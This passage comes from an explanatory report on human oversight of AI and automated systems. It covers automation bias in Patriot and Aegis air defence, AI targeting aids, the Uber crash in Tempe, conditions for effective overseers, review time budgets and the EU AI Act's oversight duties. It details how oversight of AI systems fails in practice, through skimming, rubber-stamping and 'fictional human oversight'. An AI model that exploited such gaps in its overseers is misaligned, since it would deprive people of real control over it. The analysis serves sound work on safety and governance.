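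Experiments with current AI suggest that giving people a reason to be careful reduces over-reliance on AI advice but doesn't eliminate it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports studies in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. People with access to it became much more confident and much less accurate. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, people asked for the advice less, overrode it more often and gave more right answers. They also admitted ignorance somewhat more often, but still far less often than people who had no AI. This held whether they had to request the advice or saw it automatically.

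These experiments tested rewards. They did not require participants to justify their answers to a manager or record whether participants checked the advice elsewhere. The result still matters here because a nurse's doubt about a score often starts as uncertainty. If a confident answer on the screen makes nurses less likely to recognise that they do not know, they will have fewer doubts to report, even on a ward where reporting is safe.

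Accountability can also make people hide their doubts. Recruiting News Network's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI Generated Decisions*, a short article extract, describes bank officers who had to explain AI decisions they did not fully understand. They masked their uncertainty, but several customers noticed, and some moved to a competitor. Similarly, a nurse who expects blame for every missed error has reason both to check the software carefully and to conceal the errors that slip through. A hospital could reduce this conflict by asking nurses to explain how they checked a score, without punishing them when a careful check turned out wrong.

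### Whether an organisation can install a better culture

Kroll and colleagues warn against assuming that a hospital can buy a safety culture along with its software. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed in 2009 that engineers often treat culture like an operating system they can install. In Kroll and colleagues' view, culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power. It affects which actions people can imagine and consider legitimate, but does not by itself make those actions happen. For example, a junior pilot may feel entitled to overrule a senior one, but the decision will stand only if the airline is prepared to accept a short-term loss.

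The objection counts against several popular remedies. A workshop on psychological safety is unlikely to achieve much if managers keep rewarding speed. Appointing a devil's advocate may not help either. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which the role had little effect when the dissent was not authentic or the rest of the group saw it as a formality.

Instructing people to check a system has similar limits. In a second experiment in Skitka's NASA report, 144 students did the flying tasks alone or in pairs. Neither telling them that they must verify the aid's instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one significantly reduced their errors. Adding a second crew member did not help either, although that person also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. Students who were taught how people come to rely too much on automation followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions on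 average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce.

An organisation can act before its culture improves. A hospital cannot simply decide that nurses will feel safe, but it can change who receives their reports, forbid managers to punish them for reporting, and decide in advance what it will do if the reports are right. Kroll and colleagues accept this, and point to aviation and medicine, where protected reporting schemes make it safer for individuals to disclose hazards. Liu and colleagues recommend explicit protection for people who slow down work to raise a concern about an AI system.

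Kroll and colleagues' best example of deciding in advance is the error budget, a limit on how much a service may fail, which engineers often use when running large online services. If a service exceeds the limit, the company can delay new features. Senior leaders can usually override the delay, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a review afterwards. Because the company has already agreed how to balance safety against speed, an engineer who asks for a delay does not have to argue the whole case each time.

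A hospital could decide before launch that if the software missed five surgical patients in a month, it would suspend the alerts for surgical patients until someone had investigated. A nurse who reported the fifth miss would then be applying an agreed rule instead of asking a busy manager for a favour. This rule would not settle whether the nurse should also have the authority to switch the software off.

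The analogy is imperfect, because a company can measure downtime automatically and loses money from it, whereas the death of a patient the software missed may look like an ordinary death. Counting only the misses that nurses reported would also give managers who wanted to keep the software a new reason to discourage reports. The hospital would do better to search patients' records for misses and compare the total with the number that nurses reported. If the records contained 12 misses and nurses had reported two, the hospital would know that nurses had either not noticed or not reported most of the errors, and could ask them which.

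## Air defence, military autonomy and automated driving

An army can order its soldiers to trust or question software, which a hospital can only encourage its nurses to do. The US Army and the US Navy have taught their crews to use similar air defence systems in nearly opposite ways, so comparing them is a rough test of how doctrine (official guidance on how to fight) affects trust.

### Patriot and Aegis

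The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis use radar to track aircraft and missiles, and can guide interceptor missiles towards those that seem hostile. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the two systems in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. With either system, the crew can decide whether an object on the radar is a friend or an enemy, or leave this to the software. The crew can also approve each launch, or let the system fire unless someone stops it.

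During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, which the think tank CNAS (2017) identifies as a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Three aircrew died. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, investigated all three incidents and published a short summary of its classified report.

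Patriot's software had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radar. The board often lacked the data to establish exact causes, but it identified three general failings. The electronic system for telling friend from foe worked very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries had such weak links to other radars, and sometimes to their own headquarters, that a crew could be "very much alone". Finally, the Army ran Patriot largely automatically and had trained its crews to trust the software.

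This training suited the war the Army had prepared for. A ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time to decide, and in a heavy attack a crew that checked every target would be too slow. But Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the coalition soon controlled the air over Iraq, so the batteries mostly saw friendly planes. In 30 days they encountered nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights.

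The software rarely made mistakes with friendly aircraft, but those mistakes made up a large share of its launches. It helped to shoot down two friendly aircraft, or about one in 20,000 flights. Patriot also engaged all nine enemy missiles, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up only about 0.2% of engagements. A crew could therefore have watched the software handle thousands of friendly aircraft correctly and still have had good reason to doubt it when it called for a launch.

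Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace the crews' trust to Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default, training that critics said consisted of rote drills instead of exercises in judgement, and Patriot's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defence branch, asked researchers in 2004 to look into crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation".

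Giving people the final decision did not solve the problem. In some incidents, Patriot was set to require human approval, and someone approved a launch against a misidentified aircraft. Breaking Defense reports that the F-18 was lost after the Army introduced measures meant to put humans firmly in control. Drawing on 35 years of work on such systems as an Army psychologist, Hawley (2017) argues in *Patriot Wars* that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

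Navy crews do more of the identification themselves. Several qualified officers and sailors help identify each radar contact, and can do so even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty and told them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not respond. A Patriot crew with a weak link to its own headquarters could hardly have done the same. But the manual also told crews to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short, so the warning did not protect an unidentified aircraft.

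In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and its crew had been warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship a year earlier. The Vincennes crew failed to use correct information from a machine, whereas the Patriot crews had accepted information that was wrong.

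Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that organisations can use the same tools very differently and that their policies can build in automation bias. The comparison only partly supports this, because the missions differed as much as the doctrine. The Army had sent Patriot to Iraq to stop ballistic missiles, not for general air defence, and a Navy crew with that job might have chosen the automatic mode too. The Navy manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes shooting, so it may reflect lessons from that disaster instead of earlier attitudes. Nobody can tell from these few shootings which service's practice is safer without knowing how many friendly or civilian aircraft each system tracked.

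In *Machine Failing* (2024), which covers both the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootings, Jeffrey Ding instead blames the way armed forces buy and develop software. In a different Patriot failure, the system tracked incoming missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists had already written a fix but did not treat it as urgent, because they assumed no crew would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented this. That is true of the crew's culture, but developers' ignorance of how soldiers use their product is also an organisational failing.

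If Ding is right, whether trust is justified depends in large part on what happens before a crew sees the system. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, goes further and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. It therefore recommends certification before the government awards a contract. The loss of the F-18 fits this argument, because new rules for crews could not repair the friend-or-foe equipment. But the Army could have changed its default mode and drills at any time, and the Defense Science Board recommended new training and more operator control as well as changes to the software and displays.

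It is too early to add a more recent friendly-fire incident in Kuwait to this record. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* says most accounts blamed a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot, but that anonymous sources told the *Wall Street Journal* a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. The investigation was still under way when the article appeared.

### Trust in the chain of command

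Records of shootings reveal little about what trust means to the people who use such systems. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024), in *Trust equals less death*, interviewed ten people from British defence and security for about an hour each. They included two Army majors, a reservist, engineers, analysts and the head of innovation in a counter-terrorism police unit. From the way these people talked, the researchers at the University of Southampton distinguished three kinds of trust:

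- Absolute trust is complete and unquestioning. One participant, a designer of autonomous submarines, called trust "the ability to be hands off".
- Interactional trust is conditional and changes with experience. A researcher who worked with underwater vehicles trusted them more each time they repeated a behaviour exactly, and less after even a slight variation.
- Self-based trust depends on a person's own understanding and control. A pilot may use an automated system only because the pilot knows how to take over when it fails.

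Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard report that less senior people, mostly in land forces, tended towards absolute trust because their training had taught them to follow orders without question. Pilots and others who made their own decisions tended towards self-based trust. People in technical, security and intelligence jobs were in between and preferred to keep evaluating a system as they used it.

A participant who had spent 23 years in the Air Force and had worked as a software engineer and a regulator said, "I trust something because I'm told to," which seems to capture the effect of hierarchy. He also compared good trust to a human team whose members work around each other's weaknesses, which is closer to interactional trust. One of the Army majors provided quotations for all three kinds of trust. The three kinds are therefore better understood as ways of thinking that one person can combine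 than as types of soldier.

The link with rank is also weak because the paper does not identify any of the ten as a private or a junior officer. A research director inside the partner organisation helped recruit the participants, so people with awkward opinions may have been less likely to take part. The researchers did not measure how well any of the systems worked, so they could not tell whose trust was warranted.

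A speaker who says "I'm told to" may simply be obeying, or may take the order as evidence that someone competent has tested the system. As with the Singapore clinic's backing, that evidence is only as good as the testing behind it. The Ministry of Defence's Responsible AI officers could help to justify such trust, but only if soldiers learn what the tests found.

Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard conclude that absolute trust is an unworkable goal, because people in dangerous jobs want and need to use their own judgement. Patriot is a difficult case for this view, because a crew facing an incoming ballistic missile has to act almost as if it trusted the machine completely. The crew can still question the system beforehand, by using exercises to learn where it fails and by agreeing when to switch off the automatic mode.

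Conditional trust may also break down when people are exhausted. A human factors engineer in the study said that when people are very tired and overloaded, it is "quite nice to go with it". The underwater vehicle researcher, who knew how engineers had programmed the vehicles, still caught themselves treating one like a sheepdog with instincts of its own. An armed force that relies on its experts to stay sceptical should therefore test them when they are tired as well as in a classroom.

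### AI decision aids in recent wars

Armed forces now use AI to help choose targets as well as to shoot down missiles. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the aircraft experiment with West Point cadets, describe how quickly this has happened. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and helps to identify targets. With Maven, about 20 people in an Army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to give senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days.

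These figures measure speed and staffing, not how often commanders rejected the system's suggestions or whether they were right to. If the 20 people had to make as many checks as the 2,000, they would have a hundredth of the time for each one, or 36 seconds instead of an hour. The real reduction was probably smaller, since many of the 2,000 must have had other jobs and the software presumably made some checks unnecessary. An armed force that wants human judgement to matter would need to record how long people spend on each target and how often they change the decision.

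Israel's use of the Lavender system in Gaza shows that targeting errors may come from the confidence threshold commanders set rather than from the person who approves a target. Kahn and colleagues say that early reports of operators having only seconds to check Lavender's suggestions were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If commanders accepted identifications with, say, a 90% chance of being correct, an analyst who followed the rules would still pass about ten wrong ones in every hundred. Training the analyst to resist automation bias would not reduce these errors, because they would result from the commanders' threshold.

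The cadet experiment also shows that an army surveying only overall trust could miss large differences in how often people follow wrong advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in AI was 0.61 among the cadets and 0.59 among the public, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The cadets were also more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while among the public more agreed.

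However, no superior told the cadets what to think of the advice, so the experiment cannot show whether cadets who doubt a machine would still doubt it after a colonel endorsed it. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying teams to find out what happens when official procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than it deserves. Such a study could have a senior officer recommend the system to half the teams, then compare how often each half accepted the system's mistakes.

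### The crash in Tempe

A company can create a similar problem without any chain of command, by assigning one person to monitor a machine and then not supervising that person. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The main source is the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

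The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
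| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; car plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Safety driver starts to steer, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's safety drivers routinely encountered them.

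Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to respond, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

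Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

The safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone. The driver was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on an earlier lap of the same stretch of road. Before the crash, the driver looked down for about five seconds, then looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

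Uber's design relied on the driver to catch the software's mistakes, and the driver behaved as if the software hardly made any. The software and the driver were not independent safeguards, because a car that usually drives well gives its driver less reason to watch the road. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare. The driver had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

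Lack of training did not cause the crash. The driver had taken a course of at least three weeks that included practice with dummies stepping into the road, and had earned a performance award a few months before the crash. The NTSB ruled out experience and knowledge of the system as factors. The driver evidently knew how to take over but did not see the need in time.

### Who was watching the driver?

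Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, after installing a tablet that made the recording easier. Uber said the change allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB found that the change gave the remaining driver more to do and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to look up.

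Uber had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even these limited checks caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in under a year. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this driver's videos before the crash.

Random checks would have taken little effort and been effective. A supervisor who looked at ten random moments of the final drive would have had about a 98% chance of seeing the driver looking down at least once. A single glance down would have proved little, since drivers also had to use the tablet, but it would have been a reason to watch more of the video.

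The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company, calling the failures of both the car and the driver "symptoms of a deeper problem", the safety culture, in TTNews' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture*.

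The NTSB had specific evidence of a poor safety culture at Uber's self-driving division, which matters because investigators can usually find signs of one after someone has died. The division had no safety department and no safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in that field. It seldom followed its own drug-testing policy, even after this crash. Investigators found no sign that drugs had affected the driver, so this lapse did not contribute to the death, but it suggests that the division neglected safety rules in general. The NTSB did not compare Uber with other developers, so we cannot tell from its report how much more dangerous this culture made the testing.

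### Oversight of automated driving since the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop with a top speed of 25 mph. It put two people in each car again and limited each person's time at the wheel to four hours per shift. A new camera system alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds ahead and braked in time.

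These changes reduced Uber's reliance on one person's attention, but they applied only to that company. The NTSB therefore recommended that federal regulators require every developer to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, instead of leaving this voluntary. It also wanted Arizona to make developers explain how they would deal with inattentive drivers, and to have experts review each application before granting a permit.

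Ordinary drivers are harder to supervise than employees. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how US regulators examined nearly 1,000 crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. In their initial investigations, the regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to play a part. They concluded that Autopilot's design did too little to keep drivers engaged.

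In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made warnings more prominent and could eventually suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update included no training, and drivers could easily ignore the written instructions. In April 2024, regulators opened a new investigation into the steering feature and the update.

Tesla's main options are to monitor drivers through the car and to restrict where they can use the software, because it cannot put a colleague in the passenger seat of every customer's car, as Uber did with its test drivers. Serious crashes are rare, so counting crashes is a slow way to learn whether such measures work. Regulators would learn sooner if they required manufacturers to compare how long drivers look away from the road before and after each software update, and to report the results.

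## Human oversight: what an organisation must provide

An overseer is a person assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene when it errs. The safety driver in Tempe had the training and the means to stop the car, but was looking down. Whether an overseer protects anybody depends on the person, the system and, to a large extent, the working conditions the organisation provides.

### Four conditions

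Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A nurse who can only type "disagree" into a box that nobody reads does not have it.
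- Epistemic access is knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. The nurse needs to see the patient's vital signs and know where the software fails, as well as the risk score.
- Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take it away, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions are a wish to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A nurse who approves every score in order to go home on time lacks them.

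An overseer who fully meets three of the four conditions can still be ineffective. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently, all four would hold about 66% of the time. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so a factory robot and a program that ranks university applicants may need different levels of each condition. They do not count competence as a separate condition because it contributes by helping the overseer meet these four.

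They think the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On this view, a hospital cannot make a nurse responsible for the software's errors just by writing that into the job description. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on oversight that involved a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. A hospital that appoints an overseer without giving that person any power may therefore have someone to blame who reasonably does not feel responsible.

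### What comes from the organisation

Causal power and epistemic access depend on the employer. An employer can also do a lot to support or damage self-control and good intentions, even though these look like personal qualities.

| Condition | What a hospital can supply | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority to override scores and suspend alerts | Overrides that need approval from a manager who has gone home |
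| Epistemic access | Patient records, a list of the software's known failures, and time | A few seconds for each case |
| Self-control | Short shifts and varied work | Hours of watching a screen on which little happens |
| Fitting intentions | Protection for staff who stop the system | Targets that reward quick approval |

Conflicting duties are a less obvious problem. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to pick the best candidates and check that the AI's rankings are fair. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to interview people who look weaker on paper, doing one job well means doing the other badly. An organisation could avoid this by giving the two jobs to different people.

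Requiring overseers to file a report when they override the system, but not when they approve its output, can also discourage them from intervening, because approving is easier and safer for them. Making people accountable has had mixed results in experiments, and this rule would probably make oversight worse. A hospital could instead ask overseers to explain briefly a random sample of their decisions, including approvals.

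*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that spells out more of the organisation's role. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so someone must assign it, train people for it and give it a place in the organisation. Oversight usually needs at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects single outputs, as when a radiologist changes an AI-written report. Systemic oversight looks at many outputs over days or weeks and can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

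The layers matter because an overseer in one often cannot fix a problem that belongs in another. A nurse can override a wrong score but cannot retrain the software, so the hospital has to give the nurse a way to report the problem and employ someone to receive the report.

Gaube and colleagues also divide monitoring into three steps. The relevant information has to reach the overseer, who then has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Hospitals that respond to every missed error with more training address only the last two steps, which doesn't help when the laboratory result that would have exposed the error arrives two hours late.

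Specialists at a 2025 seminar developed the framework through discussion, and nobody has yet shown that organisations using it suffer less harm. Its creators tried out a template based on it in four fields. In the hiring case, filling in the template showed that two people were both formally in charge of oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. An organisation that finds this on paper can fix it before it leads to a mistake.

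However, Herrmann (2026) points out in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. This applies to a nurse's written authority to suspend the alerts.

### 240 outputs in 480 minutes

Time is the resource organisations most easily forget to provide. For example, an overseer might have an eight-hour day, or 480 minutes, to review 240 outputs from an AI system, 12 of which are wrong. A proper check takes six minutes and catches 90% of errors, so the overseer can check 80 outputs this way, a third of the total. Skimming an output takes two minutes and catches 30% of errors.

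| How the overseer spends the day | Errors among the outputs reviewed | Share caught | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims all 240 | 12 | 30% | 3.6 |
| Properly checks a random 80 | 4 | 90% | 3.6 |
| Properly checks the riskiest 80 | 9 | 90% | 8.1 |

The first two methods find equally few errors. An overseer who skims misses more than eight errors a day, and telling them to be more careful does not give them more time. A manager might still prefer skimming because it allows the organisation to report that a person reviewed every output.

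Checking everything properly would take three overseers 1,440 minutes in total and would find 10.8 errors. One overseer who knows where to look would find three-quarters as many. This assumes that the riskiest third contains nine of the 12 errors, but the method beats skimming as long as that third contains more than four, the average for a random third.

Someone has to identify the risky outputs, which takes knowledge of the system's errors. Selecting them by the system's own confidence can lead the overseer to check the wrong ones. If the system is most confident when it is wrong, the third of outputs with the lowest confidence might contain only two errors, of which the overseer would find 1.8 on average.

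Sterz and colleagues describe a more rigorous method called conformal prediction. The system gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has only one answer, the system accepts it automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, this restriction made the joint decisions more accurate. But with a 95% guarantee, up to 12 sets in 240 could still lack the right answer on average, and a person limited to those sets could not choose it.

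Any method of selection leaves some outputs unexamined, so the overseer should check a few of those too. Suppose the overseer checks the riskiest 70 outputs and ten random ones from the remaining 170. If the nine errors are spread evenly through the riskiest third, this finds about 7.3 errors a day instead of 8.1. But it also gives the organisation 200 random checks over 20 working days, which should find about four errors. If they find 15, the organisation will know that it has misjudged which outputs are risky.

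Overseers can also do harm by rejecting correct answers, and Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can introduce errors and biases. A hurried overseer who wrongly overturned just 2% of the 228 correct outputs would add between four and five errors a day, more than the 3.6 that skimming removes. The danger is greatest when the overseer is worse at the task than the system, as with the generalist doctors and the hard diagnoses.

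People with too little time to check an AI's work may not choose the best method. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. The experts often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades.

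Some experts liked concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This may keep an overseer motivated, but there is no reason to expect the errors to be in those tests. The workshops covered how the work felt and what would improve it, so they are better evidence about motivation than about catching errors. The experts wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the task and contact with other overseers. An employer that provided all of these might still have to tell overseers to check the tests they find boring.

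### Trust that helps and trust that gets in the way

An overseer who ignores 160 outputs to check 80 properly is relying on the system for those 160. Good oversight therefore needs some trust in the system. Someone who distrusted every output equally would go back to skimming them all. Oversight also depends on trust in the organisation. A nurse is more likely to suspend the alerts if they trust managers to support that decision, and more likely to report a pattern of errors if someone has acted on such reports before.

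But trust in the system also makes people watch it less. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is then rational to attend to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, this habit becomes what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call learned carelessness.

Up to a point, this is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose the system in the example improves until only 1.2 of its 240 daily outputs are wrong, and the overseer relaxes and catches only 10% of the errors. About 1.1 errors a day would get through, compared with 3.9 before the improvement, when an attentive overseer checked the riskiest third of outputs. People would therefore be better off with the improved system, even with a careless overseer.

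The system may later get worse, perhaps because the hospital begins to treat different patients. If 12 outputs a day are wrong again and the overseer still catches only 10% of them, an average of 10.8 errors a day get through, while the hospital may believe it has a safeguard. An organisation that expects its overseer to catch a sudden failure also has to keep that person in practice during long periods with few errors.

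### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. It bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine.

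Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and how independently the system acts. When a system identifies people remotely, for example from their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

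The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system. It must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or rights. It must report serious incidents immediately, keep the system's logs for at least six months where it controls them, and tell workers before it uses such a system at their workplace.

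These duties cover causal power and epistemic access fairly well, but they are vaguer about the other two conditions, and neither article mentions how much time an overseer should have. "Necessary support" could include time, but Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The overseer who skims 240 outputs a day would miss 70% of the errors even if they were competent, trained and authorised to stop the system.

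Article 4 covers AI systems in general and concerns AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough of this knowledge. In July 2026 the EU weakened this duty in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

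The EU argues in the introduction to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. This argument is reasonable for an office that uses AI to draft letters, but it does not apply to people who oversee high-risk systems, for whom Article 26 still requires competence. General courses are weak protection in any case, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors.

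The same amendments postponed the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, with the weaker wording from 27 July 2026 |
| Oversight (Articles 14 and 26) for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
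| Oversight for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Older systems that are not intended for public authorities are exempt from the oversight duties unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A private hospital could therefore keep using alert software it bought in 2027 without ever having to meet those duties. The Commission may also limit the requirements, including those in Article 14, for some regulated products where other EU laws protect people equally well. Article 26 is not among the rules it may limit in this way.

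As of December 2026, a European hospital must take steps to address its staff's AI literacy, but the AI Act does not yet oblige it to give an overseer competence, authority or support. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on applying Article 26, which would be a good place to address the time overseers need.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules like these can do harm. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms; 23 were proposed or enacted laws. A typical case is a judge who decides whether to follow an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Green found that most of the research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. Green also found that, as a result,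 the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame onto the judge or caseworker.

The second flaw is the more original point, and the time-budget example shows how it could work. A regulator might refuse to allow a system that makes 12 serious errors a day. The agency then promises that a person will review every output. If the regulator assumes that reviewers catch 90% of errors, it expects only 1.2 a day to remain and approves the system. In practice the reviewer skims, and 8.4 a day remain. Without the promise of oversight, the regulator would not have approved the system, and the public would have faced none of these errors.

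Green proposes that before an agency can use an algorithm, it should first have to justify using one at all, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. He does not want to abandon human oversight or ban algorithms.

Organisations can respond to the first flaw by measuring whether their reviewers have any real influence. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, share much of Green's worry and use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where reviewers cannot in practice exercise independent judgment. They recommend minimum review times, access to the original evidence, a named person responsible for the system's safety, and agreed thresholds for withdrawing the system. They also recommend tracking how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they override the system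 and how many planted errors they catch.

Planted errors are the most informative of these measures. Suppose reviewers approve 99% of a system's outputs. As Kasneci and Kasneci point out, a high approval rate can mean that the system is very good or that the review is a formality. If the reviewers also catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the system is probably very good. If they catch only two, the organisation has found out, before anyone was hurt, that its oversight barely works. Planting errors also makes errors less rare, which may help reviewers stay alert. The organisation must remove every planted error before it can affect a real decision.

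Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, explain why regulators may settle for checklists instead of experimental tests of oversight. A checklist is cheap, and an inspector can use it to confirm that there is a stop button and that the overseer has attended a course and been warned about automation bias. But an organisation could pass every check and still find only 3.6 of 12 errors. Proper tests need people who know how to run experiments, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Small companies would find them hardest to afford.

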